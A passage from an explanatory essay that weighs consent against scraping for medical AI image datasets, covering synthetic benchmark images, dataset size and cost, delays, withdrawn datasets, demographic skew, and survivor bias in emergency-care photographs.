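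Only 60 of the 160 studies had a low risk of bias, so even the modest gains are uncertain. But about three-quarters of the studies used an older type of generator, and newer generators may do better. The review covers diagnostic images, so its results may not carry over to photographs of a ward.

Synthetic pictures are a particular problem in a benchmark. If a generator draws a drip with the tube in the wrong place, a model that detects the error may lose marks. Even if a doctor checked every picture, the test would still measure how well models perform on generated hospital scenes rather than real ones. Synthetic pictures are more useful as extra training data, or for replacing a bystander's face in a real photograph.

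### Does consent make datasets small, late and skewed?

For rare diseases and emergencies, asking for consent often produces datasets too small to be useful, and defenders of scraping can cite Kole Hospital's 66 photographs as evidence. But SCIN, which was also gathered with consent, has more than ten times as many pictures as the second version of the scraped mpox dataset MSLD. A test set can also be small, and Stanford's 12 consenting mpox patients were enough for a useful check.

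Cost is a much stronger objection for general-purpose models. At Sony's price of $10.75 a picture, the more than five billion pictures listed in LAION-5B would cost over $50 billion. Xiang and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to collect pictures ethically at the scale needed to train such models, but that doesn't excuse a team that needs only a few hundred from getting permission.

Consent does not always cause delay either. Vanderbilt's researchers received mpox data as soon as their collaboration with Congolese and American health institutes began. They had published results by mid-September 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt, NIH and the Institut National de Recherche Biomedicale team up* (2022). That was about three months after Ahsan and colleagues released the first scraped dataset. The Vanderbilt team could move quickly because the mpox data already existed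 and the team had already built software to measure rashes in cancer patients. Hospitals that routinely ask for consent, as the Melbourne clinic does, will have pictures ready for the next outbreak of a known disease, but scrapers will still be faster when the disease is new.

Scraping can also waste time later. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets of people, seven of which had been withdrawn by their makers. Researchers who had built on those seven could no longer send others to the original source to check their results.

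Volunteers are never a perfect sample. SCIN, for example, has too few men and older people. But scraped datasets are also skewed, towards people who appear online or interest news editors. About 45% of FHIBE's pictures came from Africa, compared with 3% or less in three well-known collections made without consent. FHIBE has too few older people, but Sony knows this because it asked participants their age, and it can recruit more. Ray and colleagues cannot easily measure the same bias in ERVQA because they had no contact with the patients.

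Requiring consent biases a dataset against the sickest patients, and better recruitment cannot remove that bias. Some patients are too ill to agree, and relatives may not know what the patient would have wanted. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) adds that a guardian's consent is not enough if the vulnerable person seems unwilling. With an ethics committee's approval, a hospital could photograph emergency care, store the pictures securely and ask patients for consent once they had recovered, deleting the pictures of anyone who refused. The dataset would then contain mostly survivors, and a model that did well on it might still fail on the patients who were closest to death.
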